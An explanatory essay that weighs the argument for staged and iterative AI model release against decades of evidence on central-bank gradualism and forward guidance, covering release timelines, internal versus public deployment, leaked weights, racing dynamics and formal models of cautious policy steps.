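# Does gradual, staged release of AI help societies adapt? The case tested against central banking

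## What staged release is, and how central banks shape expectations

Staged release is the practice of releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model in steps, by size, user group or function, rather than all at once to everyone. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues that releasing increasingly capable models in steps gives society time to adapt. AI offers only a few years of evidence on how people and institutions respond to such a series of changes. Central banks have moved interest rates in small steps and talked publicly about the steps to come for decades, and economists have measured what happened next.

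### Four things called gradual

People call at least four different policies "gradual", and a company can follow any one of them without the others.

One way to stage a release is to put out a smaller model first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It released four versions over nine months, ranging from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to about 1.5 billion. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) hoped the delay would give researchers time to prepare for misuse and the public time to get used to trusting text a little less.

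A company can also release the whole model to selected users first and to more users later. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes a US executive order under which developers can choose to give federal agencies confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them.

Both of these are forms of staged release. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the point of staging is to give the developer time between stages to watch for malicious users and study possible harms. That interval has no standard length, though serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. It can also end early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights (the file of parameters that lets anyone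 run a model) afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successive, more capable models to users so that developers and society learn from each before the next. Each model should follow the last fairly soon, so that no single step is large. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to arrive at one decisive moment, but now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, developers make the next system safe by learning from real use of the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI attributes its initial refusal to release GPT-2 to the older view. The company is best known for both staged release and iterative deployment, and it presents the latter partly as an argument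 for releasing models rather than as more of the same caution.

The remaining policy is to slow development itself, so that more capable models are built later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, argues for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

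A company can practise iterative deployment, staged release or slowed development without doing the other two. Suppose it finishes a new model every three months. If it releases each one to everyone the day it is finished, it practises iterative deployment without staging releases or slowing development. If it keeps three models for its own staff, then gives the fourth to twenty hospitals and, two months later, to everyone, it can truthfully call the release staged, but the public jumps four generations at once. If it instead trains one model a year and releases it to everyone on the first day, it has only slowed development.

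Anthropic's announcements of November 30, 2026 make the same separation in practice. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not change the availability of its current models. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That pause keeps new models from the public but does not by itself slow their development. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using each frontier-advancing model for research on improving later ones, a measure that Lotz (2026) described as experimental in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new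 essay*. The wait restricts only the company's internal use of a model.

### Internal and public deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use "exclusively for the developing organization". External deployment means making it available to anyone outside that organization. If twenty hospitals use a model under contract, for example, its deployment is external but not public. Deployment becomes public when anyone can use the model by signing up, paying or downloading it.

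Companies use every model internally first, if only for testing. Stix and colleagues expected this period of internal use to lengthen. A model that can do the work of AI researchers helps its owner build the next model, so a company that is ahead has a reason to keep its best system for itself and sell a weaker one. Some systems might never be released. This was a forecast, and they acknowledged how little outsiders know about what companies run internally.

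That ignorance matters for gradual release because a company could release public models in small, even steps while the best model it uses internally pulls further ahead. When a public model misbehaves, users notice and complain, and the company often fixes it. Internal use produces no such signals, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, and most current rules place their obligations at external release. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it offers the public, and a smooth record of releases does not reveal its size.

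### One short rate and many long ones

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money, and it is usually responsible for keeping inflation low and steady. Its main tool is the policy rate, a short-term interest rate that it sets. The US central bank is the Federal Reserve, or Fed. Its policy rate is the federal funds rate, at which commercial banks lend to one another, mostly overnight. On October 28, 2026, the Fed kept its target for that rate at 3¾ to 4 percent (Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*).

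Almost no household or firm borrows at that rate. Spending depends on the rates for mortgages and company loans, which lenders set in financial markets. In *Central Bank Talk and Monetary Policy*, a speech he gave as a Fed governor, Bernanke (2004) explained that these longer-term rates depend on the path people expect the policy rate to take. They can even fall while the policy rate rises. Over three meetings in 2004, the Fed raised its rate by 0.75 percentage points, and the yield on ten-year government bonds fell by almost as much. Fears of inflation had eased, and investors expected further rises to come more slowly than they had thought in June.

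A small example shows the mechanism. A lender with money to spare for two years can lend it for two years at a fixed rate, or lend it for one year and then lend it again at whatever the one-year rate has become. If one route clearly paid better, lenders would crowd into it until the advantage disappeared. So the two-year rate settles close to an average:

two-year rate = (one-year rate now + one-year rate expected next year) ÷ 2

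This leaves out compounding, which hardly matters here, and the extra return that lenders may want for tying up their money. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the central bank sets the one-year rate directly. The rate is 4 percent and everyone expects it to stay there next year, so the two-year rate is also 4 percent. Now the bank keeps its rate at 4 percent but announces that it expects to set 5 percent next year. If everyone believes this, the two-year rate rises at once to (4 + 5) ÷ 2 = 4.5 percent, and a firm taking out a two-year loan of $200,000 will pay about $1,000 a year more in interest.

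| What happens | One-year rate now | Expected next year | Two-year rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the announcement | 4.00% | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| Bank announces 5% for next year, and everyone believes it | 4.00% | 5.00% | 4.50% |
| Same announcement, and people give it even odds against no change | 4.00% | 4.50% | 4.25% |
| Bank raises its rate by a quarter point, and people expect a reversal | 4.25% | 4.00% | 4.125% |
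| Same rise, and people take it for the first of several | 4.25% | 5.00% | 4.625% |

A central bank gives what economists call forward guidance when it says publicly what its future policy is likely to be. In August 2003, when investors expected an early rate rise, the Fed stated that it could keep rates low "for a considerable period". Investors changed their minds, and by Bernanke's account interest rates fell on loans of every length. He and two colleagues also studied 116 Fed decisions since July 1991, tracking prices from fifteen minutes before each one became known until forty-five minutes after. The content of the Fed's statements accounted for about 68 percent of the movement in the five-year government bond yield in that hour, and the rate decision itself for 12 percent. The decisions had so little effect largely because traders had already guessed most of them. The study measured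 the reactions of professionals, and households may not follow the Fed's statements as closely.

The Fed has recently tried saying less. At Kevin Warsh's first meeting as chairman, in June 2026, it cut its statement to 132 words, from 341 in April, and left out forward guidance. The two-year government bond yield rose from 4.05 percent before the meeting to 4.16 percent the day after, according to ABC News' *A quieter Federal Reserve could mean volatile markets, higher rates* (2026). Investors were also hearing a new chairman explain himself for the first time, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the Fed saying less.

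The even-odds row of the table shows that the same words move the two-year rate half as far when people doubt the bank. Credibility is how far others believe that the speaker will carry out an announced plan. If nobody believed the bank, the two-year rate would stay at 4 percent until the bank acted. Bernanke told his audience that "talk is of no value" unless markets believe the Fed intends to follow through, adjusting its plans as the economy changes.

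A central bank's habits also shape expectations, and the last two rows of the table differ only in habit. In an earlier speech, *Gradualism*, Bernanke (2004) imagined a central bank known for undoing every change at its next meeting, whose decisions would have essentially no effect on long-term rates. The Fed's actual habit is gradualism, which means moving toward a goal in small steps in the same direction. Between June 1989 and September 1992 it lowered its rate by 675 basis points in 24 steps, 21 of them of 25 basis points. People who know this habit expect several more rises after one small rise, so in the example a quarter-point step lifts the two-year rate by 0.625 points. The alternative, which Bernanke called "cold turkey", is to go to the intended rate in a single step. He granted that this would also move long-term rates, because people would expect the change to last. The advantage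 he saw in gradualism was that it influences long-term rates with smaller swings in the short rate.

Small steps are not proof of a deliberate policy of gradualism, however. The economist Glenn Rudebusch argued that the Fed responds promptly to events and only looks gradual because the economy itself changes slowly. Bernanke reported that later studies generally needed both explanations, deliberate gradualism and a slowly changing economy, to fit the record. The same doubt applies to iterative deployment, because a company that releases every model as soon as it is ready will also take small steps as long as each round of training brings a modest improvement. If the improvements get larger, the steps will too, unless the company chooses to hold something back.

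Central banks and AI companies are comparable because both introduce powerful changes in steps while other people plan around them. A family choosing a mortgage has to guess next year's interest rates, and a hospital deciding which skills to train has to guess what next year's models will be able to do. But a central bank controls its policy rate without a rival and can reverse a rise at its next meeting. An AI company controls only its own releases, cannot recall weights that others have copied, and competes with firms that may release first.

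## The argument for gradual release, premise by premise

OpenAI has restated its case for gradual release every year since 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "is better than a sudden one". He argued that it would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, try the systems for themselves, adjust the economy and pass regulation. He hoped that releasing weaker versions first would avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". If releases began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race, he wrote that the company "would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment".

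Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI based the argument on its newer view that AI progresses continuously. It reasoned that if AGI arrived in one leap, all people could do beforehand is practise for it, by treating today's systems more cautiously than their abilities seem to warrant. Miles Brundage, the company's former policy lead, disputed its claim that the GPT-2 release reflected the older view. According to Fortune (2025), he said the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment.

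By the end of 2025, Altman was calling iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever" and the industry standard, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025). The next month, Ziad Reslan, of OpenAI's product policy staff, explained the rationale on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* and took questions about whether the strategy had always worked as intended (Frazier and Reslan, 2026). The April 2026 version of the argument, in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), emphasizes time most. Altman wrote that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that this "requires time". He added that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy.

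OpenAI has also described a future in which the argument might fail. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) sets out two schools of thought. In the first, AI resembles earlier technologies such as the printing press, so society has a chance to adapt and the usual policy tools work. In the second, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, spreads faster than any earlier technology. Society would then struggle to adapt in the "normal way", and OpenAI doubts that typical regulation would help much.

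### Developers learn, society adapts

Arguments for gradual release usually combine two claims. In its 2025 account, OpenAI wrote in a single sentence that iterative deployment improves its understanding of safety and misuse and gives society time to adapt. A company could gain that understanding even if society failed to adapt.

The evidence for developer learning is fairly good. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. As an example, it said that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI could do this because the hackers used the models through its own service. If they had had copies of the weights, they could have run the models on their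 own machines without OpenAI knowing.

That episode shows a developer finding a problem and responding to it, but it doesn't show whether the hackers' targets became harder to attack. The two claims also call for different intervals between releases. A company may learn what it needs from two weeks of heavy use, while a hospital may need two years to replace an insecure records system. If the company sets its schedule by its own learning, the hospital will still be replacing its system when the next model comes out.

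In the same comment, OpenAI made the claim about society more precisely. If tests show that a model poses severe risks, the developer may need to warn infrastructure operators before wide release, "to create both time and motivation" for defensive work. OpenAI compared this to security researchers' custom of keeping a newly found software flaw quiet until the people responsible for the software have had time to fix it.

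### What adaptation consists of

"Time to adapt" means little unless we specify what people would do with the time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. Adaptation also includes seizing benefits, but they leave that out of their analysis. They describe harm as the result of a chain of events: a developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, and an initial harm follows, which leads to wider consequences.

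Adaptation works on the later links of this chain. The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends emails tailored to particular employees to break into a company's systems. The company can avoid some attacks by making its staff's names and contact details harder to find. It can defend against the rest by training staff to recognise them and by letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can remedy a break-in, or at least limit the damage, by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand.

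Some invented numbers show how these measures combine and how they differ from holding a model back. Yearly losses are roughly

losses = attempts × share that succeed × loss per success

| Situation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Loss per success | Yearly losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has the model, nobody has adapted | 1,000 | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Limited release halves the attempts, nobody has adapted | 500 | 5% | $20,000 | $500,000 |
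| Everyone has the model, and avoidance, defence and remedy each cut their term by a fifth | 800 | 4% | $16,000 | $512,000 |

The last two rows look almost alike, but the reduction in harm from limited release ends once everyone gets the model, while the reduction from adaptation remains. Low harm during a staged release is therefore poor evidence that society has adapted, and harm after wide release is a better test. Bernardi and colleagues accordingly class staged release as a way of changing how a capability spreads, and they recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt.

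To use that time, in their account, a society has to repeatedly identify risks, find and assess possible responses, put the best ones in place, and measure whether they help. Staged release helps most with identifying risks, because observers can watch how AI is used on a limited scale. It helps much less with putting responses in place, which depends on shared understanding, on institutions with money and staff, and often on cooperation between countries. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, so more time to study the problem would not have helped much.

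### Six premises

For gradual release to bring about adaptation of this kind, six things have to be at least roughly true:

1. Small steps are safer and more informative than large ones.
2. Notice lets people prepare.
3. Predictability does not lull them.
4. Companies keep the plans they announce.
5. The interval between steps is long enough for institutions to respond.
6. The company releasing a model controls the pace.

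OpenAI states some of these premises outright and leaves others implicit. Each could be false, and it helps to decide in advance what evidence would show that.

The preference for small steps assumes continuity. A small step is safer only if a small increase in capability brings a small increase in danger, and it is informative only if experience with one model carries over to the next. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts both in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He lists several OpenAI releases, including GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, that he thinks may have suddenly opened up new kinds of use. He expects the most important discontinuities to come later, when existing precautions stop working. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" than the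 last few. Because that forecast covers years rather than single releases, it is compatible with many small steps. A modest upgrade would count against the premise if it caused serious harm of a kind that nobody had seen any trace of in the previous model.

Altman said in The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023) that people need time to reckon with the idea of sharing the Earth with a powerful new intelligence. He had no regrets about ChatGPT, which the magazine called "a way of serving notice". Researchers could test whether notice works by comparing people who had early warning with similar people who had none. If hospitals that knew of a new hacking capability six months before its release were no better protected on release day than hospitals that learned of it from the news, the premise would fail for hospitals. OpenAI's own remarks are not encouraging. Three years after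 ChatGPT, the company called the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". In September 2026, Pachocki was "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. These remarks are impressions, and people might have been even less prepared without the releases.

People can also stop worrying after a steady series of releases. If ten models in a row do no great harm, a manager may cut the budget for checking the eleventh, which is reasonable only if the danger isn't growing from model to model. GPT-2 is the standard example. Altman now calls the early worry about it "misplaced", whereas Mowshowitz thinks it looks silly only in hindsight, since in 2019 nobody knew what the effects would be. It would count against this premise if precautions weakened as uneventful releases accumulated, with testers spending less time on each model and firms giving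 the models more access to their systems, even as the models became more capable of doing damage. Regular releases make planning easier, so anything that strengthens the case that gradual release gives people notice may weaken this premise.

Preparing costs money, and people who prepare because of an announcement lose money if the company changes its mind. After a few such losses they will wait for the release itself, and announcements will no longer give them time to prepare. If companies repeatedly dropped firm commitments as soon as they became burdensome, that would count against the premise. A revised forecast would not, because a forecast is not a commitment. Much of what OpenAI has published is worded so loosely that it is hard to break. Altman's 2023 condition for changing course, for example, has no threshold. In April 2025 the company announced that it might "adjust" its safety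 requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The company is being more honest about competition, but outsiders have less to rely on. Keeping one commitment can also mean disappointing people who relied on another. When the company called off a launch in 2026, as reported in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, it acted in line with its safety statements, but anyone who had planned around the model had to plan again.

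Whether the interval is long enough depends on what has to happen in it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, uses an average repair time of about 63 days for software flaws, which gives a rough benchmark. The US executive order allows federal agencies at most 30 days of confidential access, so a flaw found on the first day and repaired in the average time would still be open when that period ended. Urgent repairs can be faster, but schools, courts and labour markets will mostly take longer to adapt. The premise fails if institutions are still responding to one model when the next arrives and fall further behind with each release. A constant lag would be less serious because institutions would still respond to each model, though late.

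One way around the problem, proposed in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), is to tie the length of defenders' early access to a model to concrete milestones, such as tested patches and help for organizations that could not otherwise install them. An institution that needs 63 days would then get them, provided the developer can wait that long.

That proviso is the premise about control. A developer can hold back its own model, but it can't hold back the capability if others can build it too. Bernardi and colleagues give a sense of how quickly others catch up. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3. It would be evidence against the premise if a company held back a capability to give defenders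 three months and a rival offered it to everyone after one. Governments can also slow releases. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). If the request slowed the release, society got its extra time from the government's intervention rather than the company's own policy.

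The argument depends on some of the six premises more than others. It mostly fails if the interval between releases is too short or if nobody can control the pace. If announced plans turn out to be unreliable, people can still adapt to models they have already seen, so gradual release loses only the benefit of advance warning.

### Is the phrase too vague to test?

Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, thinks the argument for gradual release contains nothing to test. In his opening remarks at a company conference in 2023, Altman twice praised "gradual iterative deployment", once as the best way to address AI's safety problems. Mizrahi replied in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023) that the phrase is "utterly empty as a safety measure", since releasing a product repeatedly does not by itself fix its faults. He imagined a drug company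 using the same words about a medicine with known safety problems. Before general sale, drug companies have to show that a product is safe and effective in trials on volunteers who have given informed consent, and he wanted the same for AI.

He is right about the phrase as Altman used it on stage. OpenAI's written statements are better because they describe a mechanism, in which the company watches how people use a model, finds abuse and acts on it. Drug trials also differ less from iterative deployment than he suggests, since they too proceed in stages, from small groups to larger ones, and continue after approval. But trials have a rule for stopping, which iterative deployment mostly lacks. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, on the condition that developers also use it "to figure out when to stop".

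The comparison with medicine is also limited because a drug trial measures effects on the people who take the drug, while a phishing email harms someone who may never have used the model that wrote it. A trial on consenting users would miss that harm, however carefully the company ran it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats staged release to limited groups as one of several layers of safeguards, which seems more defensible than Altman's description of it as the "best way".

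OpenAI has recently moved toward a stopping rule. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also proposes a series of capability thresholds, each of which developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. In a commentary of the same title, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". Whether he is right depends on who sets the thresholds and who can enforce them.

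### Races and hidden jumps

A more serious objection is that releases shorten the time they are supposed to provide. Scott Alexander made it in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), a reply to Altman on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argued that the research behind even a harmless chatbot advances the state of the art and so brings forward the date at which AI becomes dangerous. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. If the new date was right, researchers had eight years left to work out how to control such systems instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

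ChatGPT is the main evidence for this objection. Mowshowitz calls its release a "starting gun" for spending on AI. In early 2023 he described "ChatGPT fever" in China and a plan by Elon Musk to found a competitor to OpenAI, although he also thought China was putting censorship ahead of AI development. The timing fits the objection well, but it doesn't show how much of the rush would have happened anyway, a little later, after another company released a chatbot.

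Alexander also pointed out that Altman's argument, taken literally, supports a much slower policy than OpenAI's. A company that really wanted society to adjust would release one model and wait until people had adapted before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

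The usual reply is that progress would have continued in private and ended in a larger jump. Altman told The Atlantic that OpenAI could have "just built this in our building here for five more years" and then had something "jaw-dropping", with the public unprepared for the shock. Alexander offered three more replies on OpenAI's behalf. A careful developer that leads the field can slow down later, when it can study the dangerous systems themselves and each extra month of research is worth more. Research done now uses up the easy improvements, so later progress depends on building ever larger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. An early, limited disaster might also frighten governments into acting while there was still time.

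He doubted all of these. Leads had not lasted. Within months of OpenAI's releases, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models, and small startups had comparable image generators. The plan also requires companies that hurried for years to become cautious just when they have the most to lose by slowing down.

The objection and the reply are partly about different lengths of time, the time safety researchers have to work and the warning the public gets. Suppose a company working in secret would need six years to reach a dangerous level of AI, and would show the public nothing until the end of year five. The public would get one year of warning. Now suppose the company instead releases a first model today and improved ones every few months, and the resulting race cuts the six years to four. Safety researchers inside the company lose two years, as Alexander fears, but everyone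 else gets four years of warning instead of one, as Altman hopes. If the race cut the six years to less than one, the public would lose warning time too.

The dispute is largely about how much public releases speed up the whole field, which nobody has measured well. The reply about hidden jumps also depends on the gap between internal and public models staying small. If that gap grows, the public can still face the jump that Altman described, after living through the race as well.

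## Small steps under uncertainty

Economists have found that whether small steps are safer than large ones depends on which kind of mistake does the most harm. In his speech *Gradualism*, Bernanke gave three reasons for a central bank to move slowly. It doesn't know exactly how strongly its actions affect the economy, so a large move might overshoot. A habit of small steps gives it more influence over long-term interest rates. Slow changes also give banks and households with variable-rate mortgages time to adjust. The first reason, uncertainty, applies most directly to AI, because no company knows exactly what a new model will do once millions of people use it.

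### The unfamiliar putter

Bernanke explained the argument with a game of miniature golf. A player on the last hole will win unless she hits a disastrous shot, but she has never used this putter. She should hit the ball more softly than she would with a familiar one. The ball will probably stop short, but she can putt again. William Brainard, an economist at Yale, had shown in 1967 why this is good advice.

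Suppose a policymaker wants to change some outcome, such as inflation, by a certain amount, the gap. She takes a policy step of size P, and the outcome then changes by

change = kP + u

Here k is the effect of each unit of policy, and u is everything else that happens, which averages zero. She doesn't know k. She knows only its average, k̄, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how far k typically lies from that average. She wants to make the squared miss as small as possible on average, so a miss of 2 counts four times as much as a miss of 1. If k and u are unrelated,

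average squared miss = (gap − k̄P)² + σ²P² + variance of u

The term (gap − k̄P)² is the square of the distance by which she expects to fall short. The term σ²P² is the uncertainty that her own action adds, and it grows with the square of the step. Nothing she does affects the variance of u. A larger step therefore reduces the expected shortfall but adds uncertainty, and the best step is the one where a little more P would make no difference:

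−2k̄(gap − k̄P) + 2σ²P = 0

best step = k̄ × gap ÷ (k̄² + σ²)

With k̄ = 1, σ = 0.5 and a gap of 4, the best step is 4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2. If she knew that k was exactly 1, she would take a step of 4.

The simplest case with these numbers is one where k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Leaving out u, the possible results are:

| Step | Change if k = 0.5 | Change if k = 1.5 | Average squared miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
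| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 | 32 |

Compared with a step of 4, the cautious step of 3.2 raises the possible shortfall from 2 to 2.4 but cuts the possible overshoot from 2 to 0.8. On average it leaves 0.8 of the gap to close, so another cautious step is needed. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) derives the same rule for a central bank with an inflation target. The rule offsets only part of a shock, so the bank has to respond again to what remains.

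The formula supports less caution than people tend to take from it. In the example, k could easily be half or one and a half times what the policymaker expects, yet she should shorten her step by only a fifth. She should halve it only if σ is as large as k̄. Uncertainty about u doesn't justify any caution. If she knew k, she should take the full step even if she had no idea what else might happen to the economy.

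Bernanke added that small steps let policymakers see how the economy responds before they decide how much further to go. But by the same equation, small steps also make k harder to estimate. After one step, she can estimate k by dividing the change by P, which gives k + u/P, so halving the step doubles the error. Suppose u is typically about 1. She can then estimate k to within about 0.25 from a single step of 4, but only to within about 1 from a step of 1, and even the average from four steps of 1 is off by about 0.5. Small steps therefore give her less information in total, but she gets some of it before she has gone the whole way, which is useful only if she is willing to stop or change course because of it.

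### When falling short is worse

Bernanke then supposed that the hole is on a plateau, and that a ball that doesn't make it up the slope rolls back and out of bounds. A player with an unfamiliar putter should now hit the ball harder than she would with her own. In the table, if any change smaller than 4 is a disaster, the step has to be 8, which produces a change of 4 even if k is 0.5. The best step rises from four fifths of the full distance to twice the full distance, although the uncertainty is the same as before.

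The Fed was in roughly this position in 2001. Inflation was drifting down toward deflation, and policymakers judged that doing too little was riskier than doing too much. By June 2003 they had cut the policy rate by 550 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in thirteen steps, nine of which were 50 basis points each. Nearly all of the Fed's earlier cuts after 1989 had been 25 basis points.

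Another exception arises when a central bank doesn't know how persistent inflation is. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, showed that the bank may then do best to respond more strongly. Suppose inflation is 4 points too high and somewhere between half and all of the excess will carry over into next year. Next year's excess could be 2 to 4 points. If the bank first cuts the excess to 1 point, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 1. A strong response therefore makes future inflation more predictable, whereas in Brainard's case it makes the outcome less so. Söderström found that uncertainty about the other parameters still favours a weaker response.

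Economists have studied other kinds of uncertainty too, with mixed results. The Bank of England article concludes that errors in measuring the economy probably call for caution, because a policymaker may be responding to a rise in output that never happened. But if she doubts her whole model of the economy and wants to limit the damage in the worst case, she may need to be bolder. Bernanke granted that no general rule covers all these cases, but he still thought gradual policy normally does better, because it had done so in most simulations of realistic economies.

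### Why a small step can carry a large message

Bernanke had doubts about part of the argument from financial stability. Central banks are said to move slowly to avoid shocking the bond market, but a small interest rate rise can still move bond prices a lot if people expect it to be the first of many. He concluded that the predictability of rate changes matters more for the bond market than their size.

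Stein and Sunderam (2018), in *The Fed, the Bond Market, and Gradualism in Monetary Policy*, built a model of this problem. Suppose the Fed learns something that investors don't know, and as a result wants its policy rate to end up 100 basis points higher. If it raises the rate by 100 at once, long-term rates will jump by about as much, and the Fed dislikes such jumps. So it raises the rate by 25 and hopes that investors will think the news was minor. But investors know that the Fed moves slowly. In the simplest version of the model, they work out its intentions like this:

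implied change in the Fed's goal = step ÷ share of the distance they think a step covers

If investors think each step covers half the distance to the Fed's goal, they infer from a rise of 25 basis points that the goal has risen by 50. If they think each step covers a quarter, they infer a rise of 100. In that second case, long-term rates jump by as much as if the Fed had raised its rate by the full 100 at once, although its rate is still 75 short of the goal.

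The Fed would do better to move the whole way, but each time it decides, it is tempted not to. It weighs two costs: the squared distance between its rate and its goal, and the squared jump in long-term rates multiplied by a number θ, which measures how much it dislikes such jumps. If investors think a step covers a share κ of the distance, the Fed's best choice is to cover

κ² ÷ (κ² + θ)

If θ = 0.16 and investors expect the Fed to make the full rate change it wants, the Fed prefers to make only 86 percent of it, because investors will then underestimate the change it wants. Once they expect 86 percent, the Fed prefers 82, and this continues until both settle at 80. The Fed now raises its rate by 80 basis points when it wants 100, and investors correctly infer that it wants 100. The bond market is no calmer than if the Fed had made the full change and investors had expected it to.

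Caution can also become self-fulfilling. When investors expect tiny steps, they react so strongly to each one that the Fed becomes afraid to take larger ones. In one of Stein and Sunderam's numerical cases, a Fed with the same preferences could settle at moving either 73 percent or only 8 percent of the way to the rate it wants, depending on what investors expected at the start.

In practice, investors can't tell exactly what the Fed knows from its rate changes, partly because it moves rates in round quarter points. This lets the Fed hide some of its information, so its caution does calm the market a little. Slow steps also steady a ten-year rate more than the very long-term rate in the basic model, because a ten-year rate depends on the path of short-term rates as well as where they end up.

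Records of the Fed's meetings partly motivated Stein and Sunderam's work. In March 1994 the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, argued for moving rates by 25 basis points rather than 50. He thought the larger move would cause instability, largely because it "is not enough to remove the question of where we are ultimately going". That reasoning supports moving straight to the final rate as much as it supports a smaller step. Stein and Sunderam also counted mentions of financial markets in 216 meeting transcripts and found that their frequency rose about fourfold between 1985 and 2011. They called this analysis simplistic and did not claim that their model explains all of the Fed's gradualism.

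### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Brainard's formula assumes that the policymaker has a known target. AI companies have no agreed level of capability to aim for, so they can't use the formula to decide how large a release should be. But the reasoning behind it still applies, and for AI it depends mainly on whether a release can be reversed, whether its effects show before the next one, and whether harm grows smoothly or only past a threshold.

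A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it, much as a central bank can undo a rate change. Even central banks find this harder in practice than in theory. Greenspan recalled in 2004 that colleagues had made deep rate cuts on the understanding that they could always reverse them, and added that "reversing is not all that easy". Copied weights can't be recalled, even if the company never meant to publish them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) recounts how Meta offered the weights of its Llama model to approved researchers and officials on February 24, 2023, and someone leaked them to the public by March 3. Users can strip the safeguards from such a model, and its developer can't repair a flaw in everyone's copies. Releasing weights too early is therefore a permanent mistake, while releasing them too late loses some months of benefit.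 This difference makes the case for a small first step stronger than Brainard's formula implies, because the formula treats both mistakes alike.

Sometimes a half-measure is the dangerous choice, as on Bernanke's plateau. Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in software that a thousand hospitals use, and the maker sends the repair to a hundred of them first. Anyone who gets hold of the repair can study it to find the flaw, so the other nine hundred hospitals may be in more danger than before. The maker should repair as many systems as possible at once. Söderström's result also applies more to defences than to releases. If nobody knows how long a new kind of fraud will last, it may be better to respond strongly at the start, even if the models are released gradually.

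Small steps also protect people only if someone can see the effects of each step before taking the next. Suppose the policymaker in Brainard's example takes her step of 3.2 and must decide again before anything has visibly changed. She still sees a gap of 4, takes another 3.2, and on average overshoots by 2.4. AI releases now come quickly enough for this to be a concern. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) lists the major releases of four leading companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The list has six release dates in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025, so the average interval fell from about two months to a little over three weeks.

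Three weeks is far too short to show what a model does to hiring or to the way children learn to write. By the time such effects appear, people will have used several later models, and researchers will struggle to tell which one caused them. The problem is worse because several companies release models, so each can leave a sensible pause between its own releases while the public still gets a new model every few weeks.

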